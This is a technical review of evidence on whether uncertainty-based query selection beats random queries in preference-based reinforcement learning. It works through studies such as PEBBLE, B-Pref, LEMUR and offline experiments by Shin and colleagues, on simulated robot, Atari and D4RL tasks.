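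These figures make it less surprising that selection showed no consistent benefit on Atari. At these budgets, the number of answers often wasn't what limited the agent, and run-to-run variation could easily hide a modest gain. The figures don't rule out a gain at a few hundred answers, or from kinds of questions that neither system asked. The two systems also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so differences between them in the table, such as the gap on Breakout, don't show whether random queries are better than selected ones.

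Ibarz and colleagues gained much more from demonstrations. They estimated that preferences provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time, far less than a recording of expert play provides. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 answers did better than one with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. Demonstrations didn't help in every game, and they hurt performance on Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly.

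The system also used the recordings to create comparisons without asking the teacher. It paired each clip in the initial queries with a random clip of expert play and marked the expert's as better. A first batch of 500 queries, with two clips each, produced 1,000 more comparisons. These improved performance on the three games that are hard to explore and made little difference on most of the others.

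### Conflicting accounts of the follow-up

Later authors have described the 2018 study in incompatible ways. Clarke wrote that Ibarz and colleagues had omitted active selection. Hu and colleagues listed the study among those that score queries by entropy or ensemble disagreement. They also cited it, together with the paper that introduced PEBBLE, as evidence that carefully designed selection often does only slightly better than random queries.

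Clarke's account is the accurate one, but it leaves out why Ibarz and colleagues drew their queries at random. They considered disagreement sampling slower and no better. They didn't report a marginal gain or use entropy sampling, so any evidence for Hu and colleagues' claim has to come from PEBBLE.

Clarke made a smaller mistake about the 2017 paper, writing that it found disagreement sampling slowed down training. Ibarz and colleagues made that observation. The 2017 paper reported only that disagreement sampling impaired performance on some tasks.

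## What did PEBBLE and the B-Pref benchmark find?

PEBBLE is the remaining source for Hu and colleagues' claim that carefully chosen queries often do only slightly better than random ones. Lee and colleagues compared uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling on simulated robots. Disagreement and entropy sampling, the two uncertainty-based rules, produced better agents than uniform sampling on a four-legged robot but made no difference on two simpler robots. Later in 2021, the same three authors and Anca Dragan published *B-Pref*, which compared more rules and added less reliable teachers. They reported the comparison of rules only for the four-legged robot.

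### What PEBBLE changes

At the start of training, an agent moves more or less at random, and a teacher has little to choose between two clips of random twitching. Ibarz and colleagues had solved this with recordings of expert play. PEBBLE instead lets the agent explore by itself for 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, before it asks anything. During this pre-training, the agent earns more reward the further it gets from the states it has already visited:

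exploration reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour in the replay buffer)

A state whose k-th nearest neighbour is 2 units away earns a reward of 0.69, and one whose k-th nearest neighbour is half a unit away earns −0.69, so the agent moves towards unfamiliar states.

PEBBLE's other change is to rescore its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues tested both changes on Quadruped-walk, where a four-legged robot must learn to walk. Rescoring improved performance significantly, and adding pre-training then improved learning speed and final return. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers matched an agent trained on the true reward. Their updated version of the 2017 method didn't match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers.

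The comparison between PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method doesn't measure the value of query selection. Both chose their queries by uncertainty, PEBBLE with entropy sampling and the 2017 method with disagreement sampling, and they also differed in their learning algorithms and pre-training.

Both changes could also affect how much selection helps. Pre-training makes random queries more varied, so uniform sampling starts with better queries. Rescoring applies each improvement in the reward model to all stored experience, so a well-chosen query might have a larger effect than in the 2017 system. Lee and colleagues didn't test selection with these parts removed, so it is unknown which effect is larger.

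### Three rules on the same tasks

To isolate the effect of query selection, Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk with uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling. They ran each rule ten times with a budget of 1,400 queries, asking 70 every 20,000 steps. PEBBLE already trains three reward models to make learning more stable, so disagreement sampling doesn't require training extra models, whereas it did for Ibarz and colleagues.

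Both uncertainty-based rules beat uniform sampling, but Lee and colleagues didn't say by how much. They plotted the mean and standard deviation of the ten runs but gave no table of scores. The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary. With ten runs, the standard error of the mean is about a third as large, so two rules can differ reliably even if their shaded bands overlap.

The gain didn't appear everywhere:

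| Task | Uncertainty-based rules compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Quadruped-walk | Better |
| Walker-walk (a two-legged robot) | No extra gain |
| Cheetah-run | No extra gain |
| Drawer Close and Window Open (a robot arm) | Little difference |
| The other robot-arm tasks | Generally better |

The results on Walker and Cheetah may partly reflect the large number of answers. The comparison of the rules used 1,400 answers, which was enough for PEBBLE to match true-reward training on both tasks. As with the 2017 robot tasks, a better rule may have had little left to improve. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE with 700 and 400 answers in their main experiments, but they didn't report a comparison of the rules with those smaller numbers.

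The PEBBLE paper also reports agents trained on the authors' own answers. With 50 queries, a simulated hopper learned to do a backflip, and with 200, the quadruped learned to wave a front leg. Each trial took at most an hour of a person's time. These trials show that PEBBLE can learn from a few human answers, but they did not include a comparison with random queries.

### The B-Pref benchmark

Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to compare preference-based methods on the same tasks with the same simulated teachers. Its four tasks, which had all appeared in the PEBBLE paper, are Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button (Button Press) and sweeping an object into a hole (Sweep Into). The agent receives measurements such as joint positions instead of camera images, and the hidden true reward gives frequent feedback on progress. Lee and colleagues left images and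 sparse rewards to future work.

B-Pref runs its simulated teacher in six versions, the perfect one and five with a single flaw or habit:

| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the larger true total | No flaws |
| Stoc | Draws its answer from the Bradley-Terry formula | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer to one query in ten | Error rate 10% |
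| Skip | Rejects a query if both segments earn too little | Threshold of 10% |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two totals are close | Threshold of 10% |
| Myopic | Gives the last steps of a segment more weight | Each earlier step counts 0.9 times as much as the next |

The 10% thresholds for Skip and Equal are relative to the current agent's performance, so they rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns 500 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment earns 25, so the Equal teacher declares a tie when two segments' totals differ by less than 2.5. For the Myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight.

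Stoc gives wrong answers mostly on near-ties, and picks the worse of two segments less than 1% of the time if they differ by 5 points. Mistake gives wrong answers on 10% of queries, however far apart the segments are. A rule that seeks out near-ties should therefore get more wrong answers from Stoc than uniform sampling does, but no more from Mistake.

In the comparison of learning algorithms, wrong answers from the Stoc and Mistake teachers often made both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method perform poorly. Lee and colleagues tried softening the answers, so that a win counted as 0.95 instead of 1, but this helped only marginally on Walker with the Mistake teacher and 500 queries.

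### How B-Pref measures success

B-Pref's main score is the normalised return, which is the agent's return as a fraction of the return from training on the true reward. This makes scores comparable across tasks with different point scales. For the robot-arm tasks, B-Pref uses the share of successful attempts instead of the return.

B-Pref summarises ten runs by the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest, roughly the middle five or six runs. If the runs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the ordinary mean is 0.61, while dropping two runs from each end gives an interquartile mean of 0.70.

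The interquartile mean limits the effect of a few unusual runs on a comparison, but it can also hide a benefit. If better queries raised the two failed runs in this example to 0.60, the ordinary mean would rise to about 0.72 and the interquartile mean would stay at 0.70. A selection rule that mainly prevents occasional failures could therefore look no better than random queries. Lee and colleagues also plotted the mean, the median and the optimality gap (how far scores fall short of a target, usually 1), which can reveal such cases.

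Each score comes with a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. The bootstrap draws ten scores at random from the ten runs, allowing repeats, and calculates their interquartile mean. It repeats this many times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the intervals of two rules don't overlap, chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap. If they overlap slightly, the difference may still be real.

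### Six ways to choose queries

Lee and colleagues then compared six selection rules on Quadruped-walk, using PEBBLE as the learning system:

- uniform sampling,
- disagreement sampling,
- entropy sampling,
- coverage sampling, which picks pairs that differ from one another,
- disagreement followed by coverage, and entropy followed by coverage, the two hybrids.

Each rule had ten runs with a budget of 1,000 queries and ten with 2,000. Query sessions came every 30,000 steps, with 100 queries each under the smaller budget and 200 under the larger, so both budgets ran out after about ten sessions. As in 2017, the reward models were still untrained when they scored the first batch, so selection could be informed for only about 90% of the queries.

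Disagreement and entropy sampling outperformed the other rules. Coverage sampling didn't improve on uniform sampling. Lee and colleagues didn't discuss the two hybrids separately, but their wording implies that both did worse than plain disagreement and entropy sampling.

Coverage sampling performed weakly even though batches of 100 or 200 queries should contain many near-duplicates, the problem that coverage and the hybrid methods address. Near-duplicates may do little harm in this task, or coverage sampling's rough distance measure may fail to detect them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because Lee and colleagues tried only one distance measure.

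B-Pref calls the uncertainty-based rules "superior" but, like PEBBLE, presents its results as charts and learning curves and doesn't quantify the advantage in the text. It also doesn't discuss which confidence intervals overlap or whether the advantage holds for every teacher. A breakdown by teacher would matter most for Stoc, where near-ties lead to extra wrong answers and the advantage of uncertainty-based rules should shrink.

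Lee and colleagues compared the selection rules only within each of their two budgets. They could have compared across budgets to estimate how many answers selection saves, which the 2017 ablation couldn't show.

Neither paper ranks disagreement sampling against entropy sampling. Entropy sampling favors near-ties, which should hurt it more with Stoc than with the Oracle, whose answers are never random. If the two rules still performed about equally, three networks may be too few to give disagreement sampling its theoretical advantage. In that case, a system that doesn't otherwise need an ensemble could save compute by using entropy sampling.

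### More ties, better agents

With the Equal teacher and 2,000 queries on Quadruped, disagreement and entropy sampling drew a larger share of ties than the other rules, yet their agents earned higher returns, which is surprising if ties are wasted queries. Lee and colleagues expected this was because highly uncertain queries "provide significant information to the reward model", but they didn't measure that information.

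We can use the fitting procedure to check whether the explanation is plausible. A tie counts as 0.5, so it pushes the reward model's prediction toward 0.5, in proportion to how far away it is. For pairs A and B from the earlier example, the table compares this push with the push from a clear answer in favour of the first segment.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Push from a tie | Push from a clear answer |
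|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.95 |
| B | 0.51, 0.51, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.52 |

A tie label on pair A corrects two members that were confident in opposite directions. All three members already predicted a near-tie on pair B, so the same label changes almost nothing there, although it may stop later training from pulling that pair's two scores apart. Disagreement sampling ranks A higher. Entropy sampling uses a single network's prediction, so it ranks the two pairs almost equally if that network is the member that predicts 0.55 for A.

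Lee and colleagues' explanation therefore fits disagreement sampling better than entropy sampling. If informative ties were the main cause of the higher returns, disagreement sampling should have the advantage with the Equal teacher. Entropy sampling probably benefits more from the queries that didn't end in a tie, since a clear answer changes the model a lot when it had predicted roughly even odds.

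The higher returns could also have caused some of the extra ties, rather than resulting from them. A better agent walks more steadily, so more of its segments earn similar total rewards, and the tie threshold rises with its return.

The rising threshold also affects old clips. When the agent earns 800 points per episode, the Equal teacher declares a tie for any gap under 4 points. Two clumsy clips from early in training that earned 1 and 3 points then count as a tie. If an uncertainty-based rule often picks such clips from the replay buffer, it will collect ties that provide little information about how to walk well.

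An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting every rule choose from the same fixed set of clips and measuring how accurately the resulting reward models predict new comparisons. The agents' progress couldn't influence the share of ties in that test. Lee and colleagues compared the share of ties only with the agents' returns.

In B-Pref, Quadruped agents also did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the Oracle, which suggests that ties aren't wasted. The Oracle must pick a winner even when the two segments' total rewards differ by a hundredth of a point. Such answers push the reward model to exaggerate the difference, whereas a declared tie does not.

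People may not declare ties so reliably. *PB²* (2025), a method that trains a population of agents to find more varied behaviour, includes a simulated teacher that answers at random when two segments are close. The paper attributes this teacher to B-Pref, but B-Pref's Equal teacher declares a tie instead. On average, a random answer pushes a model in the same direction as a tie, but any single answer can be badly misleading. On pair B, a random answer pushes each ensemble member by about 0.5 in an arbitrary direction, while a declared tie barely moves them. Rules that tend to select near-ties would then collect more random answers, so the finding that more ties accompany better agents may not hold for teachers who guess.

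### How far the result reaches

Lee and colleagues concluded that the effects of design decisions "are varied depending on the task setups". This is more cautious than their finding that uncertainty-based rules were superior on Quadruped. Their study of query selection shows results for only one task, so it can't establish that the effect of selection varies by task. They tested query timing on more tasks, and asking more questions early or late in training brought no big gain in most of them.

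The evidence that the benefit of selection varies with the task comes from PEBBLE, which found an advantage on Quadruped and none on Walker. Although B-Pref includes both tasks, it shows its new comparison only on Quadruped, where Lee and colleagues already had reason to expect a gain. The result usefully repeats that gain with two other budgets and more competing rules, but it doesn't show that the gain is common.

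Hu and colleagues' description of the gain as marginal fits Walker, Cheetah and the easiest robot-arm tasks. It fits poorly for Quadruped and the harder robot-arm tasks, where Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty-based rules did better. Together, the PEBBLE and B-Pref papers support the conclusion that choosing queries by uncertainty helped PEBBLE on some harder tasks, by an amount the text doesn't state, and did little on easier ones. The results don't establish how often a new task will benefit, and they aren't two independent confirmations because the papers share some authors, code and tasks.

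### A default for later work

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method pre-training and disagreement sampling, so any difference between them came from the learning algorithms. They wrote that they applied the same settings to the agents trained on the true reward, but disagreement sampling can't affect those agents because they don't use queries.

The choice also made disagreement sampling part of the benchmark's reference results, although PEBBLE used entropy sampling by default and neither paper had shown that disagreement was better. Researchers who want to compare a new method with the published scores have a reason to keep the same sampling rule, and they may then use it in their other experiments without testing it on their tasks.

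Later work follows this pattern. *PRIMT* (2025), which uses large pretrained models to provide feedback, builds every method it compares on PEBBLE, selects the pairs with the highest variance across an ensemble, and allows up to 20,000 queries. *UBP2* describes disagreement and entropy as commonly used rules and reports that its own rule consistently beats both on difficult robot-arm tasks. That comparison omits uniform sampling, so it doesn't show whether either standard rule beats random queries. *LEMUR*, by contrast, selects queries at random by default.

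## Do later tests on other control tasks agree?

Later tests mostly agree with PEBBLE's. Choosing queries by uncertainty helped on some tasks and made little or no difference on others. Two groups not involved in PEBBLE tried different selection rules in their own systems and reported the results in an appendix. Neither found that uncertainty-based selection hurt performance, and neither quantified the gain. A third group wrote that disagreement sampling reliably produced the best agents, but it also said it used that rule in every experiment.

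### Selection with a pre-trained reward model

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) tried to reduce the number of queries by pre-training the reward model on other tasks. They used ten tasks from Meta-World, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks that PEBBLE also used. With 25 variations of each task and 6,000 simulated comparisons per variation, pre-training used 1.5 million comparisons. The goal was to find starting weights that would give a good reward model after a few training steps on a new task's answers.

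On each new task, the system asks 8 to 20 queries every 5,000 steps. After each session, it resets the reward model to its pre-trained weights and adapts it to all the answers so far. Disagreement sampling picks the queries from the usual pool of ten times as many candidate pairs, except in the first session, when the pairs are random. The budgets range from 200 queries for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole, a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets. On five of the six new tasks, the agents still ended up performing as well as agents trained on the true reward.

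In an appendix, Hejna and Sadigh compared disagreement sampling with uniform sampling, using a simulated teacher and five runs. Disagreement sampling improved performance on some tasks, "particularly in Drawer Open", and made no difference on others. They plotted learning curves without giving scores, and didn't name the unaffected tasks in the text. They also didn't give separate query budgets for this test, but if they kept those of the main experiments, Drawer Open had 1,000 queries.

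Another test in the same appendix may help explain the pattern. Hejna and Sadigh halved the query budget and got nearly the same performance on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into. If halving the number of answers barely hurts performance, choosing better queries can't improve it much. Drawer Open isn't among those three tasks, which fits the idea that selection helps where answers are scarce. This support is weak, because we don't know whether selection made no difference on the same three tasks.

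The result also fits PEBBLE, which found little difference between query selection rules on the simpler Drawer Close and Window Open tasks. Hejna and Sadigh counted Drawer Open among the hardest tasks in the PEBBLE paper.

Human teachers had trouble with the selected queries because pairs with high disagreement often looked identical, differing only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints. A simulated teacher can still answer such a query correctly every time. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip queries, and they drew the first half of the queries at random in the Meta-World runs with a person. Those runs compared their method with PEBBLE, so they don't show which selection rule works better with people.

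Pre-training made the questions easier to answer. Near the end of training on Window Close, the pre-trained system's question showed a closed window and one that was still open, while PEBBLE's showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. A selection rule can only choose good questions if the reward models' predictions differ on something that matters to the task.

### A claim without a comparison

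In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) trained reward models that also learn to predict the next state. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. Both papers explain their choice of disagreement sampling in the same words: it "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" among the rules that B-Pref discusses.

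Both papers also state that they use only disagreement sampling, so none of their experiments can show how uniform sampling would have done. The claim must rest either on other runs or on B-Pref. B-Pref wouldn't support it, because its comparison of selection rules covers only Quadruped and doesn't rank disagreement above entropy. The claim also conflicts with PEBBLE's finding of no extra gain on Walker and Cheetah, two of the five main tasks in both papers. The 2024 paper repeats the sentence from the 2022 paper, so the two count as one unsupported report.

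Their scores are still useful for judging the earlier tests. The table gives PEBBLE's normalised return with disagreement sampling at three small budgets, averaged over all of training and ten runs.

| Task | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

On Walker and Cheetah, extra answers still help a lot between 100 and 500 queries. There was no gain in PEBBLE's comparison of selection rules, but that comparison used 1,400 queries and is therefore weak evidence about how selection would affect results with 100. Repeating these runs with uniform sampling would have answered this question for three tasks.

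At 500 queries, Quadruped had the lowest score of the three tasks, so it had the most to gain from better queries. It is also the only one where PEBBLE found an advantage for uncertainty-based rules.

With 50 queries on Walker, one version of the next-state prediction raised the score from 0.21 to 0.66. Without it, doubling the number of answers raised the score only to 0.34. I would treat any gain from selection as small until a study shows one as large as the gain from next-state prediction.

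### Two teachers and a cheetah

*LEMUR* compared uniform and entropy sampling on a running cheetah with two simulated teachers, one that prefers speed and one that prefers a slow gait that saves energy. Each teacher has a separate reward model, and a group of six policies learns different compromises between the two preferences. LEMUR draws its queries at random by default, so its main results don't depend on entropy sampling working, and if anything there was a mild reason to hope that uniform sampling would be enough.

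Over five runs, entropy sampling from a tenfold pool consistently did slightly better than uniform sampling. The paper plots both sets of curves but doesn't state the size of the margin or of the fixed budget. It concludes that uniform sampling recovers most of the achievable return without the extra computation.

LEMUR's way of storing queries may have limited the gain. All its queries come from the 100,000 steps that the agent collected while exploring on its own, before the teachers had answered anything. The default budget on this task is 3,900 queries per teacher, each with two 50-step segments. That makes 390,000 steps, so random queries would show each part of the stored experience almost four times on average. If the test used this budget, entropy sampling could still choose better pairings, but it could find little behaviour that random sampling had missed.

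None of these queries showed what the agent did later in training, whichever rule chose them. Hu and colleagues tested a rule that selects only queries about recent behaviour.

### Does segment length matter more?

*LEMUR* also claims that how much behaviour each query covers matters "significantly more" than which segments it contains. The evidence is a second experiment on the cheetah, with random queries and a fixed budget of 300 per teacher. Only the length of the segments changed:

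| Segment length | Steps shown to each teacher in total |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30,000 |
| 35 | 21,000 |
| 1 | 600 |

The agents with shorter segments learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps. The agents with 50-step segments then overtook them and kept improving. *LEMUR* suggests that longer segments may give the reward model more context.

Short segments may lead early because a preference between single steps makes clear which step was preferred, while a preference between 50-step segments doesn't show which steps were responsible. The reward model would then learn quickly from short segments about the little behaviour they show, but would eventually learn more from long ones.

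The experiment doesn't show that segment length generally matters more than query selection, because the two changes differ so much in size. Going from 50 steps to 1 removes 98% of the behaviour that the teacher sees, while switching from uniform to entropy sampling removes none. A fairer test would shorten the segments used with entropy sampling until it did no better than uniform sampling with 50-step segments. According to the paper, LEMUR "maintains performance even with shorter segments", which suggests that moderate changes in length don't matter much.

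Other results on length are mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that single frames did worse than 1.5-second clips for the same number of comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh, however, reported that PEBBLE improved with two changes together, shortening its segments to 25 steps and updating the reward more often.

People also take longer to judge longer clips, which tests with a simulated teacher don't capture, whereas entropy sampling adds only computation. Comparing methods at the same number of queries therefore favours long segments more than comparing them at the same amount of human time would.

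### Evidence from world models

*RENEW* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a teacher's preferences train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The experiments use 10,000 labels, a three-member ensemble and five runs. The uniform baseline gets the same number of labels at each training step, so only the query selection differs.

The paper suggests that selection helps when the system fine-tunes a world model already trained on recordings. Such a model is uncertain mainly where the recordings covered little, so the selection rule can focus queries there. A model trained from scratch is about equally uncertain everywhere, so random queries do nearly as well.

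If this idea is right, selection should help Hejna and Sadigh's pre-trained reward models more than PEBBLE's, which are trained from scratch. But selection made no difference on some of Hejna and Sadigh's tasks, and it did help PEBBLE on Quadruped. None of these studies varied pre-training and selection together, which a proper test would need.

*RENEW* also shows that comparing more candidates per query can hurt performance when the number of labels is fixed. Going from two candidates to eight yielded more information per query but cut the number of training updates from 156 to 22, and the lost updates outweighed the extra information.

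### The online tests side by side

The table below lists tests that compared an uncertainty-based rule with uniform sampling while an agent learned online. It probably misses some, since such tests are often in the appendices of papers about something else. It excludes Metcalf and colleagues because they report no uniform baseline, and *RENEW* because it trains a world model.

| Study | Tasks | Rule | Queries | Runs | Result against uniform sampling |
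|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 8 robot tasks, 7 Atari games | Disagreement | 700 (robots), 5,500 (Atari) | 5 (robots), 3 (Atari) | Worse on some tasks |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Atari games, not named | Disagreement | Not stated | Not stated | No improvement |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, 2021 | Quadruped, Walker, Cheetah | Disagreement, entropy | 1,400 | 10 | Better on Quadruped, no extra gain on the other two |
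| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, 2021 | Meta-World robot arm | Disagreement, entropy | Not stated in the text | 10 | Little difference on two simple tasks, generally better on the rest |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref, 2021 | Quadruped | Disagreement, entropy | 1,000 and 2,000 | 10 | Better |
| Hejna and Sadigh, 2022 | Meta-World robot arm | Disagreement | 200 to 2,500 in the main runs | 5 | Better on some tasks, especially Drawer Open, and no different on others |
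| *LEMUR*, 2026 | Cheetah with two teachers | Entropy | Fixed, not stated | 5 | Slightly better |

The table omits effect sizes because none of the studies gives one in its text. Without them, the results can't be averaged across studies, and words like "superior" and "modest" have no common scale. Lee and colleagues might have described an effect the size of *LEMUR*'s small margin on Cheetah as no extra gain.

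The two Quadruped results from Lee and colleagues also count as one finding. The Meta-World tests come from separate groups and use different reward models, so their agreement about the harder arm tasks is more convincing.

The only report that uncertainty-based selection hurt performance comes from the 2017 on-policy system. Every test from 2021 onwards used an off-policy agent. That change might have made selection less likely to do harm, but the tasks and budgets also changed. Testing this would require rerunning the 2017 tasks with an off-policy agent under both selection rules.

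## Does it help when the comparisons come from a fixed dataset?

With a fixed dataset, disagreement sampling usually did better than random queries, but many of the gains were small and most of the results rest on three runs. Information gain has a stronger theoretical case but did not reliably beat disagreement. In one later study, choosing queries by uncertainty saved at least a third of them on three of four tasks. In another, which allowed only ten queries per task, disagreement did no better overall than random queries.

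### Why a fixed dataset gives a cleaner test

In the online tests, the selection rule affects what the agent does, which affects the clips the rule can choose from next. Two runs that differ only in their selection rule soon choose from different clips, so a gain may come from better questions or from luck in exploration.

Offline preference learning removes this loop. Someone records all the behaviour beforehand, perhaps from a random policy or from agents doing other tasks. The system draws its queries from the recordings, fits a reward model to the answers and uses it to predict a reward for every recorded step. An offline algorithm then trains the agent on the recordings and predicted rewards, without any new interaction. Every selection rule therefore chooses from the same clips, and every agent learns from the same behaviour with different predicted rewards.

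A fixed dataset also offers many pairs to choose from. A million recorded steps, cut into 50-step segments, make 20,000 segments and about 200 million pairs. But the teacher never sees what the trained agent does, so the teacher's answers can't correct loopholes like those Ibarz and colleagues found.

### Some datasets barely need a reward

Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded actions because the recordings don't show what other actions would lead to. If an expert made the recordings, copying them produces a good agent whatever the reward. Shin and colleagues mainly used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to more reward than usual. If every reward is zero, all the weights are equal and AWR copies the recordings.

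Even a constant reward can carry information. Recordings of a hopping robot stop when it falls, so a constant positive reward gives longer episodes a higher total, and the agent learns to stay upright. On recordings of a randomly controlled hopper, AWR had a return of 129.8 with a constant reward, 123.3 with the true reward and 29.1 with zeros.

This can spoil a comparison of selection rules, as it does on the medium-quality hopper recordings, which Shin and colleagues also used to compare ensemble sizes. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100, an agent trained on a constant reward scores about 104 there. Agents with learned rewards scored 90.4 with random queries and 93.6 with disagreement sampling. Both did worse than the constant-reward agent, which used no answers to queries, so the three-point gap between them isn't evidence of better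 queries.

Shin and colleagues therefore checked 17 datasets from D4RL, a public collection of recordings, and picked out five on which a constant or zero reward clearly hurt the agent. An earlier version of the study, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), chose the same five with a different formula. For halfcheetah-random, a set of recordings of a randomly controlled running robot, the loss from a constant or zero reward was 539% by the 2021 formula and 20.0% by the 2023 one, right at the later threshold. The 2021 formula divides the loss by the true-reward return, which was only 11.0, while the 2023 formula divides it by the full range from that return down to −285.8.

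### Disagreement, information gain and random queries

On the two maze tasks, where the agent steers a ball to a target, the system began with five random queries and then selected one more per round. On halfcheetah-random it began with 50 and added 10 per round. The reported results use 5 rounds on the small maze, 10 on the larger one and 15 on halfcheetah-random, for totals of 10, 15 and 200 queries. The simulated teacher made no mistakes.

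The table gives average scores over three runs on the 0-to-100 scale. Shin and colleagues didn't publish the spread between runs. The constant-reward column shows their returns for the better of the two trivial rewards, converted to the same scale.

| Dataset | Constant reward | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
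|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Larger maze | −11 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Halfcheetah-random | 80 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | −73 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 75 | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five datasets. Shin and colleagues claim in both versions of the study that it did so on all five, but their merging-traffic result contradicts this. Disagreement was also ahead on ten of the other eleven datasets they tested, but by less than 1.5 points on four of those, and these are mostly datasets where the reward matters little.

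Dropout did worse than random queries in nine of its ten entries. The dropout version used one network instead of seven and applied dropout only to the last layer, which may make it worse at estimating the uncertainty that remains after the answers.

The gains also depend on the method used to average the three runs. In an appendix, Shin and colleagues report interquartile means, which give the middle of three runs two-thirds of the weight. The table shows disagreement's lead over random queries under each measure.

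| Dataset | Lead in the mean | Lead in the interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| Larger maze | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| Halfcheetah-random | 17.6 | 2.3 |
| Kitchen robot | 25.4 | 63.3 |

On the first three datasets, most of the lead comes from the best or worst runs. On the larger maze, random queries have a mean score of 71.6 but an interquartile mean of 90.6, which suggests one bad run. Disagreement sampling may have prevented such failures, or random queries may have been unlucky once. Three runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

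Selection had its clearest effect on the accuracy of the reward models. After ten rounds, models trained with disagreement sampling predicted more held-out comparisons correctly than those trained with random queries on all six datasets that Shin and colleagues checked, by between 1 and 10 percentage points. Higher accuracy didn't always produce a better agent. In merging traffic, disagreement sampling reached 88.1% accuracy against 84.1% for random queries, but its agent's return was 21 points lower. On the larger maze, dropout with disagreement reached 79.5% accuracy against 68.6% for random queries, but its agent scored 19 points less.

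### Did information gain beat disagreement?

With an ensemble and AWR, disagreement scored higher than information gain on 10 of the 16 datasets. Information gain beat random queries on only 10 of the 16.

Information gain averages 102.3 over the five main datasets, against 97.5 for disagreement. That lead comes entirely from the kitchen task, where information gain is 54 points ahead. Those 54 points amount to less than 0.2 in return, because an agent trained on the true reward earned a return of only 0.3 on that task. Over the other four datasets, information gain averages 88.2, random queries 89.0 and disagreement 95.7.

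Information gain had no clear advantage in accuracy either, although accuracy is closer to what the rule tries to improve. After ten rounds, it was four points more accurate than disagreement on the larger maze, equal or nearly equal on three datasets, and less accurate on the small maze and merging traffic.

The simulated teacher may partly explain this. Information gain is designed to avoid noisy near-ties, but this teacher answers every near-tie correctly. The rule would be more likely to help with a teacher that makes mistakes on near-ties.

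The ranking of the rules also changed with the learning algorithm. Shin and colleagues repeated six comparisons with conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that estimates the long-term value of actions and lowers its estimates for actions missing from the recordings. Information gain beat disagreement on four of the six. On the larger maze, where disagreement had won with AWR, information gain scored 115.4, against 33.1 for disagreement and 41.1 for random queries. A fixed dataset removes the influence of exploration, but the choice of offline algorithm can still change which rule looks best. With only three runs per entry, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

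### How many answers does the ensemble need first?

A selection rule needs some answers before its uncertainty estimates are informative. Shin and colleagues separately varied the number of initial random queries and the number of queries per round on halfcheetah-random. The returns below are interquartile means of three runs.

| Initial random queries | Queries per round | Return, random queries | Return, disagreement | Gain |
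|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 25.7 | 26.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 34.2 | 41.6 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 36.3 | 36.9 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 19.9 | 31.1 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 26.9 | 32.5 | 5.6 |

Choosing queries by disagreement beat choosing them at random in every setting, but by almost nothing with 25 or 100 initial queries. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 answers are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without any selection.

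The explanation is plausible, but the numbers fit it poorly. An ensemble that starts with 25 answers and gains 10 per round has 55 by the fourth round, more than the 50 that supposedly suffice, so most of its choices should be as well informed as those in the 50-query setting. With more answers, having enough for any selection rule to work would explain why the gap closes, but not why the return with disagreement-based selection fell from 41.6 to 36.9 when the teacher gave 50 more answers.

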